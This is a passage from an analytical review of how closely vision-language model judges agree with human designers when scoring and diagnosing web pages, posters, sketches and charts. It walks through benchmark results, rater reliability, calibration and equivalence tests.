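| 3-2 | 46.6% | 0.602 |

Zhu and colleagues take the last row to mean that the network is as accurate as a human on close pairs. It is more likely a sign of luck. The winner of a 3-2 vote often depends on which five designers happen to be on the panel, so a network that has learned the shared taste should do much worse on these pairs than on unanimous ones. Suppose that it picks the image that most designers in general would prefer 65.3% of the time, as it did on the unanimous pairs. To score 0.602 on the 3-2 pairs, that image would have to win a share $q$ of those votes, where

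$$0.653\,q + 0.347\,(1-q) = 0.602, \qquad q \approx 0.83.$$

If 83% of designers prefer an image, a panel of five would split 3-2 only about 20% of the time.

Selection may also have raised the best network's score, because Zhu and colleagues tried several versions and reported the one that did best on the same validation pairs. A variant whose text input also named the criterion scored 0.586, and one with part of the encoder retrained scored 0.528. If the best network's true accuracy on the 3-2 pairs were 0.55, its overall accuracy would be about 0.59, which is still higher than that of any ready-made system and close to that of a single designer.

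### Scoring web pages of varying quality

Four strong generators given the same brief produce four images that are hard to tell apart, but real web pages vary much more. *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, September 2026) is a test built on 1,395 working web pages, some from 386 web domains and others from generative models, with text in 29 languages. Its four tasks are scoring a page, diagnosing its faults, repairing them, and writing a new page from a description.

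For the scoring task, Deng and colleagues recruited 51 professional designers with at least three years' experience. Three designers rated each page from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions: colour, typography, imagery, layout, consistency of components, consistency of visual style, quality of the copy, and fit between images and text. Before rating, every designer studied 40 example pages, one for each score on each dimension. Deng and colleagues removed seven designers who had given everything a 1 or everything a 5, which left 44. They averaged the remaining ratings to get each page's reference score.

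A model sees a screenshot and the same criteria, and returns a score for each of eight dimensions. For each dimension, Deng and colleagues compute the Spearman correlation between the model's scores and the designers' averages, as well as the absolute error, which is the distance between the model's score and the designers' average. They then average each measure over the eight dimensions.

| Model | Rank correlation | Average error (points) |
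| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.57 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.57 | 1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.54 | 1.15 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 | 1.56 |
| AesExpert-7B | 0.13 | 1.12 |

The first seven are frontier models. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 mean that a model puts 67% to 70% of page pairs in the designers' order, much more than the 54% on TASTE. AesExpert-7B, a model specialised in judging image aesthetics, did much worse than any frontier model, but so did some open-weight general models, such as MiniCPM-V-4.6, which had a correlation of only 0.05.

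Designers' disagreement limits these correlations too. Krippendorff's alpha for the eight dimensions averaged 0.368. Deng and colleagues also report the reliability of the three-designer average, meaning the correlation to expect between it and the average of three other designers. It was 0.637, which implies a reliability of about 0.37 for a single designer. One more designer from the same pool should therefore correlate with the average of three colleagues at about

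$$\sqrt{0.37 \times 0.637} \approx 0.49.$$

By this estimate, every frontier model in the table matches the panel's average at least as well as another designer would. The estimate is rough and probably a little low, because it counts differences in strictness between designers as noise, whereas a single designer rating all the pages would apply one standard. The models could still improve, since one that perfectly predicted the average opinion of designers in general would reach about 0.80, the square root of 0.637.

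The models rank quite differently by error than by correlation. Qwen3.7-Plus ties for the highest correlation but has the largest error of the frontier models, so it orders pages well, but its scores are off the designers' scale. LLaVA-OneVision2-8B orders pages less well than any frontier model, yet has a lower error than five of them. Users can correct a consistent shift in scale if they have some human ratings. Before using GPT-5.4 to judge generated pages, Deng and colleagues fitted a curve for each dimension to convert the model's scores to the designers' scale. Without such a correction, a rule like "reject every page below 3" would reject very different numbers of pages depending on the model.

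A model can also score well overall without being able to identify what is wrong with a page. The same frontier models did far worse when Deng and colleagues asked them to name and locate specific faults.

### Finding the best and worst picture in a set

The Visual Aesthetic Benchmark, from May 2026, has a much stricter scoring rule. Feng and colleagues assembled 400 sets of about three pictures with similar subjects and used the consensus of ten experts on each set as the reference. A model sees each set in three random orders and gets credit only if it correctly identifies both the best and the worst picture all three times. Feng and colleagues report that the best of 20 frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did this on 26.5% of the sets, while human experts scored 68.9%.

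Because a model must be right in all three orderings to get credit, its score is hard to compare with ordinary accuracy. A score of 26.5% could mean that the model was right about 64% of the time in each ordering, if its mistakes were independent ($0.64^3 \approx 0.26$), or 26.5% of the time, if it gave the same answer in every ordering. The true figure is probably in between, since the models were sensitive to the order of the pictures.

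The chance level depends on consistency in the same way. There are six ways to name a best and a worst among three pictures, so a model that guesses afresh each time is right in all three orderings on one set in 216. A judge that always ranks pictures by how blue they are gives the same answer in any order and is right on about 17% of sets. The best model therefore did much better than random guessing, but not much better than a consistent, irrelevant preference. The gap between the best model and the experts is large, but it overstates the difference in taste if the experts judged each set only once and so had fewer chances to make a mistake.

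The illustrations in the UC Santa Barbara benchmark include digital painting, anime and manga styles, and pixel art, and the photographs include landscape, macro and architectural work. The remaining domain is fine art. The benchmark doesn't test whether a headline is readable or a form is easy to follow, so it is only indirect evidence about design. It does support a finding from TASTE that expert taste is partly learnable. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters on 2,000 expert examples, and its accuracy came close to that of an open-weight model with 397 billion.

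### What users like and what they do

Most designs are not made for professional designers. For *MLLM as a UI Judge*, Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2025) recruited ordinary people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Participants rated 30 interfaces, such as landing pages, receipts and catalogues, from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. The researchers kept 9,296 responses after cleaning the data. The models had to pick, from each pair of interfaces, the one that people had rated higher on average.

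Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the crowd on 60.0% of choices, GPT-4o on 59.6% and Llama-3.2-11B on 53.0%. Agreement varied widely with the quality being judged. Claude agreed with the crowd 78.5% of the time about which interface was more interesting and 68.5% about which was more pleasing to look at, but only 47.0% about which looked easier to use. GPT-4o's figures followed the same pattern, at 75.1%, 64.0% and 51.0%.

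Luera and colleagues also asked the models for ratings, and the models' overall averages were within 0.35 points of the human average. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the crowd gave almost everything a high mark. Its average for each of the nine qualities was between 5.8 and 6.3, so a model that always answered 6 would look accurate. On comfort, all three models had small errors, but their scores were either almost uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the human scores.

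Unlike ratings and comparisons, which measure what people say they like, an A/B test measures what they do. A company shows two versions of a page to different groups of visitors and counts how many in each group buy, click or sign up. A garish "buy now" button could win such a test even if every designer on a panel voted against it. WiserUI-Bench (Jeon et al., 2025) contains 300 pairs of interfaces with winners known from A/B tests, and the model has to choose which version is more likely to lead users to the intended action.

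In Bougie and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 picked the winner 61.9% of the time, GPT-4o 60.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 56.3%. With only 300 pairs, the gap between GPT-5 and Claude may be partly chance. These figures average the results from showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5 picked the winner in both orders for only 31.1% of pairs, compared with 25% for random answers.

GPT-5 was somewhat more accurate on A/B tests (61.9%) than on the designers' choices in BetterApp (55.4%). The pairs were different, so this gap does not show that behaviour is easier to predict than taste. The two targets still need separate tests, because a judge that predicts A/B winners well may still be a poor guide to what designers would approve. Likewise, a judge's agreement with designers is little evidence that it can identify which design will bring in more sign-ups.

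Bougie and colleagues' fine-tuned model averaged 74.3% on WiserUI-Bench, but its published figures are inconsistent. Its reported accuracy was 62.1% when the winner came first and 86.4% when the winner came second. If both figures are correct, the model was right in both orders on at least 48.5% of pairs (62.1 + 86.4 − 100), but the published figure is 44.3%. The size of its lead over the general models is therefore uncertain.

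### Why the figures differ

How often a model agrees with people probably depends most on how close the candidate designs are in quality. Luera and colleagues grouped their pairs by the gap between the two human ratings. When the gap was smallest, all three models picked the higher-rated design barely more than 50% of the time. When it was largest, GPT-4o reached about 90% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 93%, but Llama only about 60%. Some of the closest pairs had no reliable winner, because with roughly 300 to 400 ratings per interface, a gap of less than about 0.15 points could be sampling noise. Closeness would also help explain why models look weak on TASTE, where four strong generators worked from the same brief, and better on Deng and colleagues' varied collection of web pages. Average accuracy therefore depends on the test set as well as the judge, and a judge that can weed out poor designs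 may still be useless for choosing between two good ones.

Agreement also depends on the number and type of raters. Judgments from three or five designers reflect a lot of individual taste, which no judge can predict. An average over hundreds of crowd workers is much more stable, so it should be easier for a model to match. The 60% in Luera and colleagues' study is therefore less impressive than the same figure would be on TASTE. None of these studies had designers and crowd workers judge the same designs, which makes the effect of expertise hard to separate from the effect of the number of raters.

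How closely VLM judges agree with designers can depend heavily on the question they are asked. *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), which presents a system for producing sets of related designs, uses VLM judges for narrow checks, such as whether two images show the same subject (identity) and whether the designs in a set are consistent. The judges' kappa with professional designers was 0.887 for identity and 0.885 for consistency, close to the two designers' kappa with each other, which was 0.931 and 0.893. The judges' figures exclude items on which the designers disagreed, which makes agreement easier. The identity judge also found the same subject more often than the designers did, by 2.9 points for two of the systems tested and by 14.3 for another, a difference large enough to distort a close ranking.

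Models can also judge purpose well and taste badly, or the reverse. *AesCanvas* (2026) asks whether an image suits a stated use. The best frontier model was right 91.7% of the time, while every model specialised in aesthetics scored below 30%. Training on visual appeal had apparently not taught the specialised models to judge suitability. On the yes-or-no questions, they accepted 59% to 77% of the images, although only 38% were suitable.

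Bougie and colleagues found only small gains from newer models when they compared generations on the same data. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by less than two points on the A/B pairs, and beat the older GPT-4V by about four on the designers' choices. On a set of websites that people had rated from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.412 and GPT-5.5's at 0.429, although the average error fell from 1.42 to 1.22 points. *AesCanvas* found clearer gains within model families on its question about suitability. Newer models thus seem to have improved more at identifying what a picture is for than at matching people's taste.

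Some judges now in use are newer than any model named in these comparisons. *FigmaEval* (November 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that design interfaces, uses three judges: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each of them scores every design three times on 22 criteria. Repeated judgments can average out random variation, but not a preference that all three models share. The results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Deng and colleagues' web pages are only a rough guide to how well their successors match designers.

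## When a model can stand in for an expert

A VLM is expert-equivalent on a task if it can replace an expert without making a practical difference. Its scores must differ from an expert's by about as much as a second expert's would. Testing this requires at least two experts, to measure how much they differ from each other, and a margin set in advance for how much more the model may differ.

Several weaker properties are easy to mistake for equivalence. A judge that scores every poster one point above the expert correlates with the expert perfectly, but it will approve posters that the expert would reject. A judge that deals out the expert's own marks at random has exactly the right average and no information about any poster. A judge can also rank generators correctly while misjudging most of their designs. In this invented example, designers and a judge score four designs from each of four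 generators on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Generator | Designers' scores | Judge's scores | Designers' average | Judge's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3, 5, 4, 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The judge is off by one point on all 16 designs, but it gets every average right because the errors cancel within each row. Its agreement is perfect at the system level (on generators) but poor at the item level (on single designs), with a correlation of 0.48. Someone could rely on this judge to choose a generator but not a poster, since it gives its two 5s to the wrong designs.

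Real errors cancel less completely, but a large sample reduces the effect of random ones. With 400 designs per generator, random one-point errors would typically move a generator's average by only 0.05 points. Errors that favour one generator's style don't cancel, however large the sample.

### The milk-frother study

The most favourable evidence that models can match experts comes from engineering. *AI Judges in Design* (Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues, 2025) used 934 early concept sketches of milk frothers, most of them with handwritten notes. Three novices and two experts with graduate training in a field related to engineering design had rated each sketch from 1 to 6 on uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The original researchers had trained the novices with examples that experts had chosen.

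The study compared four judges:

- GPT-4o with only the image of the sketch.
- GPT-4o with only a text description of the sketch, plus nine rated examples.
- GPT-4o with the description, the image and the nine examples.
- o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, with the same material as the third judge.

Putting rated examples in the prompt, called in-context learning, shows the model how an expert uses the scale without changing the model. The nine examples were also text descriptions, which GPT-4o had extracted from the handwritten notes. They covered the scale evenly, and the two experts' ratings matched on each one. Edwards and colleagues ran every judge three times with different examples and tested it on about 875 other sketches.

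They then compared each judge with each expert on nine tests. For most of these, the judge passed if its result was no more than 20% worse than the result for the two experts. The table gives the results for o1 and Expert 1 on uniqueness in the first run.

| Test | What it measures | Two experts | o1 and Expert 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with larger gaps counting more | 0.54 | 0.49 |
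| Intraclass correlation | Agreement on the scores themselves, beyond their order | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mean absolute error | Average gap on a single sketch | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Mean difference | How much higher one rater scores on average | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Limits of agreement | Range around the mean difference that holds about 95% of the gaps | ±2.85 | ±2.66 |
| Equivalence test (TOST) | Whether the mean difference is reliably within ±1 point | Not tested | Passed |
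| Wilcoxon test | Whether one rater's scores are systematically higher | Different | Different (failed) |
| Spearman's correlation | Agreement on the order of the sketches | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Top-set overlap | How far the two raters' sets of best sketches coincide, over many cut-offs | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The o1 judge passed eight of the nine tests here. Its results varied a lot by criterion:

| Criterion | Kappa, two experts | Kappa, o1 with Expert 1 / Expert 2 | Kappa, novices with either expert | Average tests passed by o1, Expert 1 / Expert 2 |
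| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniqueness | 0.54 | 0.49 / 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 8.0 / 8.7 |
| Drawing quality | 0.33 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.45 | 8.3 / 7.3 |
| Creativity | 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.22 | −0.07 to 0.23 | 4.0 / 6.3 |
| Usefulness | 0.59 | 0.35 / 0.19 | 0.12 to 0.35 | 3.7 / 2.7 |

The kappas are from the first run, and the tests passed are averages over three runs. Edwards and colleagues conclude that o1 was expert-equivalent on uniqueness and drawing quality. In total tests passed, it beat all three novices on drawing quality and two of the three on creativity and usefulness. It beat only one on uniqueness, but the other two each passed just one more test than it did. That is a good result for a model that had seen nine examples, though neither the novices nor the models came close to the experts on usefulness.

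The extended version in the *Journal of Mechanical Design*, *AI Judges in Design* (2026), reports that AI judges sometimes agreed with an expert more closely than the experts agreed with each other. The best example is a fifth judge, which used OpenAI's later model o3. On creativity in the first run, its average error against Expert 2 was 1.08 points, while the two experts differed by 1.26. But o3 passed seven tests against Expert 2 and only four against Expert 1.

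It is also less remarkable than it sounds when a model agrees with one expert more than another expert does, because novices can do the same. On drawing quality, all three novices agreed with Expert 2 (kappas of 0.37 to 0.45) more than Expert 1 did (0.33). Expert 1 probably had unusual standards, which made the agreement between the two experts an easy baseline to beat.

### How demanding the tests are

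The number of tests passed exaggerates how close a weak rater is to an expert. In the journal version's first run, one novice's creativity ratings were unrelated to Expert 1's (kappa −0.01, rank correlation −0.02), yet the novice passed three of the nine tests: limits of agreement, TOST and top-set overlap.

TOST is too easy to pass here because its margin is too wide. Edwards and colleagues chose ±1 point because two experts' ratings of the same sketch differed by 1.08 points on average. But TOST tests the mean difference across all the sketches, where differences in opposite directions cancel. The experts' mean difference was 0.2 points on creativity and no more than 0.7 on any criterion. A judge could be 0.9 points too generous on average and still pass, as o1 did on creativity against Expert 1.

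Top-set overlap barely separates good raters from bad ones. The unrelated novice scored 0.56 and the two experts scored 0.58, both above the pass mark of about 0.46. The Wilcoxon test is too strict, because with 875 sketches it detects very small shifts. The two experts failed it on three of the four criteria. Kappa and the intraclass correlation were nearly identical throughout, so using both effectively counts one test twice.

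The pass marks also depend on how well the experts agree with each other. A judge needed a kappa of 0.21 to pass on creativity and 0.47 to pass on usefulness. The o1 judge agreed with Expert 1 more about usefulness (0.35) than about creativity (0.15), but it looks worse on usefulness because the experts agreed with each other much more there. This is a fair test of whether a model can replace an expert, but it means that a very noisy rating can count as "expert-level".

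The choice of experts also affects which models pass. The journal version adds 143 sketches of smartphone holders, rated by three experts, and uses two of the experts as the baseline. Their kappa on uniqueness was 0.42, so the pass mark was 0.34. Using Experts 2 and 3, whose kappa was 0.66, would have raised the pass mark to 0.53. Against Expert 2, o3 (0.55) would still have passed, but the two GPT-4o judges given examples (0.50 and 0.44) would have failed.

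### From concept sketches to finished graphics

A concept sketch mainly communicates an idea, and the notes on it carry much of that idea. GPT-4o could judge uniqueness from the text alone, with kappas of 0.47 and 0.53 against the two experts, about the same as o1's. A poster can't be judged from a description, because most of its quality lies in how it looks.

Drawing quality is the only one of the four criteria that is mainly visual, and its results are more encouraging. Given only the image and no examples, GPT-4o had kappas of 0.28 and 0.38 with the experts, compared with 0.33 between the experts, and passed eight tests in every run of the 2025 study. Adding the text description and the nine examples reduced its kappas to 0.13 and 0.11. The examples may have been misleading, since a description of a frother doesn't show how well somebody drew it.

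Even so, judging how well someone has drawn a rough sketch is very different from judging type, colour and hierarchy in a finished layout. The experts were also engineers, not graphic designers. Sketches by many different people probably also vary more in quality than four posters from strong generators, which makes them easier to judge. The study's methods are therefore more useful than its results for predicting how well models will judge graphic design. Its weakest criterion may be the most relevant to interfaces, where the models that Luera and colleagues tested also did worst on ease of use.

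### Judges that approve too readily

Without examples, GPT-4o rated the frothers' creativity 1.9 points higher than Expert 1 did and 1.7 points higher than Expert 2 did. With nine examples and the image, the gaps fell to 0.6 and 0.4. Models do not always give higher scores than people, though. The o3 judge scored above both experts on creativity and usefulness but below both on uniqueness.

Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, tried to correct leniency with an instruction. Their system, AMUSER, sends a simulated user through the websites of British banks and fashion shops and then recommends improvements. A judge decides whether each recommendation would noticeably help that user. To check the judge, three PhD students labelled 43 recommendations. The researchers call them experts because they had two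 to four years' experience in engineering teams, but they were not professional designers.

GPT-5.4 approved 43% of the recommendations that the annotators had rejected. Chowdhury and colleagues then added an instruction to be very harsh and to reject anything that three human annotators would not all approve. This raised GPT-5.4's kappa with the annotators' majority from 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5, a newer model, reached 0.591. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.724, so the 20% rule from the frother study would set the pass mark at 0.58. GPT-5.4 would fail and GPT-5.5 would just pass.

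These differences rest on very few recommendations. If chance agreement was about 50%, the rise from 0.40 to 0.48 amounts to agreement on about two more of the 43. The human figure of 0.724 is also too high to be a good estimate of how well one expert predicts another, because it appears to describe people who had already discussed their answers. Working independently, the annotators had a kappa of only 0.38 (Fleiss' version, for more than two raters). They then debated their disagreements and changed nine labels, which raised it to 0.72. GPT-5.5 had no such discussion.

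Changing the judge had a much larger effect on the absolute results. GPT-5.4, with the harsh instruction, rated 44.7% of AMUSER's recommendations as useful, compared with 23.8% for a text-only simulator and 14.1% for a method that read only the home page's code. GPT-5.5's figures for the same three methods were 63.9%, 39.5% and 26.9%. Both judges ranked the methods in the same order, but only GPT-5.5 rated most of AMUSER's recommendations as useful.

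### Detailed checklists

Agreement can be much higher when experts break quality down into small questions. *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that make and revise charts and dashboards. Many of the tasks have a checklist that took specialists about six hours to write, and the judge marks each item 0 or 1. One checklist, for a chart of medical costs by age and smoking, has 20 items. Nine cover the data (such as whether the average for non-smokers under 30 is $4,418.57), six cover the form of the chart, and five cover its presentation (such as legible labels and a currency format on the axis).

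On 210 tasks with more than 3,000 items, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted kappa of 0.821 with human raters, compared with 0.903 between humans. GPT-4o had the lowest kappa of the five model judges, at 0.778. All five would pass the 20% rule, which requires 0.72 here.

Part of the reason is that the specialists had already decided what a good chart needs when they wrote the checklist, so the judge only checks whether it is there. Many items also have a factual answer, and the judge receives the chart's data as well as its image. The result supports using VLMs to apply an expert's standards, but it is weak evidence that they can judge design well without being given those standards. A checklist also misses whatever its writers left out, so a poster can satisfy every item and still be dull.

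*DV-World* also shows how item-level and system-level agreement can differ. Four of the five judges ranked five chart-making agents in the same order as humans did (a Kendall's tau of 1), even though none matched the humans on every item. GPT-4o's tau was 0.8 because it reversed one of the ten pairs, probably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, which the main judge scored 33.1 and 32.8 out of 100. The five agents' scores ranged from 13 to 44, so most of the order was easy to get right. A perfect tau on such a wide range is weak evidence that a judge can separate two close competitors.

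### Calibration to the designers' scale

When designers have already scored some similar work, researchers can use those scores to calibrate a judge, correcting its scores for leniency. Deng and colleagues calibrated GPT-5.4 before using it to score generated web pages in AUV-BENCH. On a scale of 1 to 5, it rated the reference pages an average of 0.81 points higher than designers had. The excess ranged from 0.50 for layout to 1.07 for the fit between images and text.

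For each of the eight dimensions, isotonic regression converts GPT-5.4's scores using the best-fitting curve that never goes down. For example, if designers had given an average of 3.1 to the pages that GPT-5.4 scored 4 for colour, a raw 4 would become 3.1. If designers had rated pages with a raw 3 slightly higher on average than pages with a raw 4, the method would give both groups the same value.

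Deng and colleagues tested the curves on pages left out of the fitting. The average error fell from 0.95 to 0.61 points, and the average excess fell to zero. But the rank correlation with designers also fell, from 0.57 to 0.51, mostly because merging scores creates ties. Calibration therefore makes sense for an absolute score or a pass mark, but not for ranking designs.

On this corrected scale, the seven frontier models' pages averaged between 2.78 and 3.18 out of 5. In pairwise comparisons by a separate VLM judge, the leading generators won nearly 80% of the time. Kimi-K3, for instance, had a calibrated score of 3.18 and a win rate of 79.5%.

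The two figures are compatible because a win rate depends on the strength of the opponents. Five of Kimi-K3's eleven opponents were much weaker models, some of which rarely produced a usable page. If it beat those five every time, its win rate against the other six frontier models was (11 × 79.5 − 5 × 100)/6, or about 62%.

The calibrated scores also need some caution, because calibration removed the leniency but left most of the uncertainty about individual pages. GPT-5.4 agrees only moderately with designers, so the pages it rates highest include many that designers thought ordinary. The fitted curve gives all of them the group's average, so even an excellent page can't get close to 5. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.51 means the typical error is only about 14% smaller than if every page got the same average score.

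The curves come from the reference pages, and GPT-5.4 may score pages newly generated by a model more leniently or more strictly than those. Pages that failed to render also count as zero, so the averages reflect both design quality and whether the code works. A score near 3 is good evidence that the raw scores were too high, but it does not show that the best generated pages are mediocre.

### What a passed test permits

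A judge that passes a good equivalence test can replace one expert on that job, with the same criterion, prompt and model version and a similar range of designs. Even a small change can stop the result from carrying over. In the 2025 version, o1 passed an average of eight or more tests against each expert when it rated the uniqueness of milk frothers. When it rated the uniqueness of phone-holder sketches, it averaged 5.7 against one expert and 4.3 against another. It passed eight, four and one tests in its three runs against the second expert, although little changed between runs except the nine examples in the prompt.

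Replacing one expert is also not the same as replacing a panel. Edwards and colleagues note that researchers usually want the average of a panel's ratings to have a reliability of at least 0.7. If one rater has a reliability of $r$, the average of $n$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

The experts' intraclass correlation was 0.60 for usefulness and 0.26 for creativity, so a reliable rating takes two experts for usefulness and seven for creativity. A model equivalent to one expert on creativity is therefore unreliable by itself. Running it seven times does not solve the problem, because the runs share most of their errors.

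A model equivalent to an expert may still save money. Edwards and colleagues estimate that o1 would cut the cost of rating 1,000 sketches by 78%, from $833 to $181. But they count the expert's time for only nine examples. In the study, those nine came from a larger set of sketches that two experts had rated identically, and the nine tests required expert ratings of hundreds more. The saving is realistic only if the same judge then rates many more designs of the same kind.

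A team considering a judge can run a smaller version of this test on its own work. Two or more designers rate a sample independently, and the team compares the judge's agreement with each designer to the designers' agreement with each other. A team choosing between generators should also check that the judge can tell close competitors apart. Picking individual designs requires a judge that agrees with designers about each design, and enforcing a pass mark also requires calibrated scores. If the team keeps the rated sample, it can repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

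## Whether the judge sees the faults in a design

Finding a fault in a design takes three abilities: recognizing that one version is worse, naming the principle it breaks, and marking where the fault is. Suppose a shop's page has five product cards with rounded corners and one with square corners. A judge might prefer a version with matching corners but fail to identify the corners as the reason, for example by citing the spacing instead. It might also identify the mismatched corners but draw a box around the wrong card.

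A judge's overall scores can match designers' scores even if the judge misses individual faults. When pages range from polished to clumsy, a judge can put most of them in the right order from a general impression. A single fault, such as one square-cornered card among rounded ones, hardly changes a page's place in that order, so a correlation over many different pages barely tests whether the judge noticed it. A better test uses two versions of the same page that differ only in a known fault.

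### Pages with deliberate faults

Deng and colleagues built such pairs for the diagnosis task in AUV-BENCH (September 2026). With professional designers, they wrote 13 rules for damaging a page by editing its code. For example, one rule changes the size of some text among items of equal rank, while others push an element out of alignment or make the gaps between similar elements uneven. Each rule typically alters about a fifth of the elements it could apply to, so the faults are local. The 660 damaged pages contain 1,209 faults, of which 713 concern typography and only 39 concern colour.

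The model receives the clean page and the damaged page in random order and must pick the damaged one. It then names the aspects of the design at fault (typography, layout, spacing, consistency of style or colour) and draws boxes around the faulty regions. A box counts if its intersection over union with the true region is at least 0.5. To complete all three steps, the model must pick the damaged page, name exactly the right aspects, and box every faulty region without any extra boxes.

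| Model | Picks the damaged page | Names the area | Marks the region | Whole chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 58.9 | 36.7 | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 55.4 | 28.2 | 19.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.8% | 43.3 | 26.7 | 15.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.2% | 42.7 | 6.5 | 2.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 79.6% | 36.2 | 7.6 | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.5% | 40.1 | 20.5 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.8% | 22.0 | 1.6 | 0.9% |
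| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.7% | 8.7 | 1.2 | 0.8% |
| Random answers | 50% | 0 | near 0 | near 0% |

The naming score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, averaged over the five areas. The marking score is F1, or $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the model's boxes that are right and recall $R$ is the share of faults it finds. Both scores are out of 100.

Six of the seven frontier models usually noticed which page was worse, but none could reliably and fully diagnose what was wrong with it. Grok 4.6 named the area at fault about as well as Kimi-K3 did but was far worse at marking the region.

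The whole-chain figure is strict because missing one fault out of five counts as a complete failure. Claude Opus 5 completed the chain on 37.4% of the 334 pages with a single fault, 13.9% of those with two or three, and 1.7% of those with four to six. The strictness explains part of the low average, but Claude Opus 5, the best model, still failed on most pages with only one fault.

These faults are artificial and may not look like real ones. To check, Deng and colleagues paired 65 of them with naturally occurring faults of the same kinds and asked three people to pick the artificial one in each pair. The three people were right 56.4% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. None of them was a designer, though, and a designer might spot the artificial faults more easily.

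### Scores that stay the same

Deng and colleagues also had two models score the clean and damaged pages separately, from 1 to 5 on each dimension. Qwen3.7-Plus gave 83.5% of the damaged pages the same overall score as their clean versions, and Qwen3.8-Max did so for 86.4%. The average change was less than 0.03 points for both models. Most scores stayed the same even on the dimension that the fault directly affected.

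Qwen3.8-Max picked the damaged page 79.5% of the time when shown both pages, so it could detect many of these faults. Its separate scores contain much less of that information. Using them to pick the damaged page, with a coin toss for ties, would give the right answer at most 13.6 + 86.4/2 = 56.8% of the time. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the same calculation gives 58.3%, close to the 60.8% it achieved when shown both pages, so it seems to have missed most of the faults either way.

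Not all of the changes that did occur are useful either. If the overall score is the average of eight whole-number ratings, it can't change by less than 0.125 points. Qwen3.7-Plus changed its score on 16.5% of pages, so the average absolute change across all pages must be at least 0.165 × 0.125 ≈ 0.021 points. The average net change was only 0.006 points, so increases and decreases largely cancelled, with at least a third of the total movement going in the opposite direction to the rest.

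The coarse scale partly explains this insensitivity. A designer might not deduct a whole point for a slightly wrong font size either, and a judge that ignores it can still sort good pages from bad ones. The insensitivity matters much more when the score is used as feedback. If a generator makes two versions of a page that differ only in the alignment of one heading, and both get a 4, GRPO gives them the same advantage and training does not favour the better one. Similarly, a program that revises a page until its score stops rising may stop with the fault still there. Pairwise verdicts, or scores calculated from the probabilities of the candidate words, might recover some of the lost detail, but Deng and colleagues did not test either as feedback.

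### Faults in posters and other graphics

AUV-BENCH always supplies a clean page for comparison. AesEval-Bench, which An and colleagues published in March 2026, gives the model only one design, and the model has to decide whether anything is wrong with it. The designs come from Crello, a collection of professional templates stored in layers. A program makes one to three random changes to a design, such as shifting an element, swapping a font, giving text nearly the same colour as its background, or replacing a picture with a blurred or unrelated one.

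A random change doesn't always spoil a design. A slightly larger heading, for example, may look fine. An and colleagues therefore showed each altered design to several trained annotators, named one of the twelve indicators, and asked whether the design was flawed in that respect. The majority answer became the label. The indicators are balance, layering, white space and alignment for layout; harmony, contrast, appeal and psychology for colour; legibility and hierarchy for type; and quality and relevance for graphics.

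For all three tasks (the yes-or-no question, the choice of region and the box), the models received the image, an explanation of the indicator, and a file with the position, font and colour of the elements.

| Model | Yes-or-no question | Choice of region | Box (average IoU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.199 |
| o3 | 71.1% | 65.8% | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 67.5% | 0.171 |
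| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.2% | 66.3% | Not reported |
| o1 | 67.1% | 63.5% | 0.129 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.9% | 58.0% | 0.051 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7% | 61.0% | 0.098 |
| AesExpert-7B | 40.6% | 28.8% | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on AesEval-Train | 69.9% | 60.7% | 0.223 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. As on web pages, they were much worse at placing a box than at answering the general question. Two boxes of equal size have an IoU of 0.2 when they share a third of their area. Part of the difficulty is that the reference answer is always the altered element. If someone moves a heading and leaves a hole in the layout, a sensible critic could just as well draw the box around the hole.

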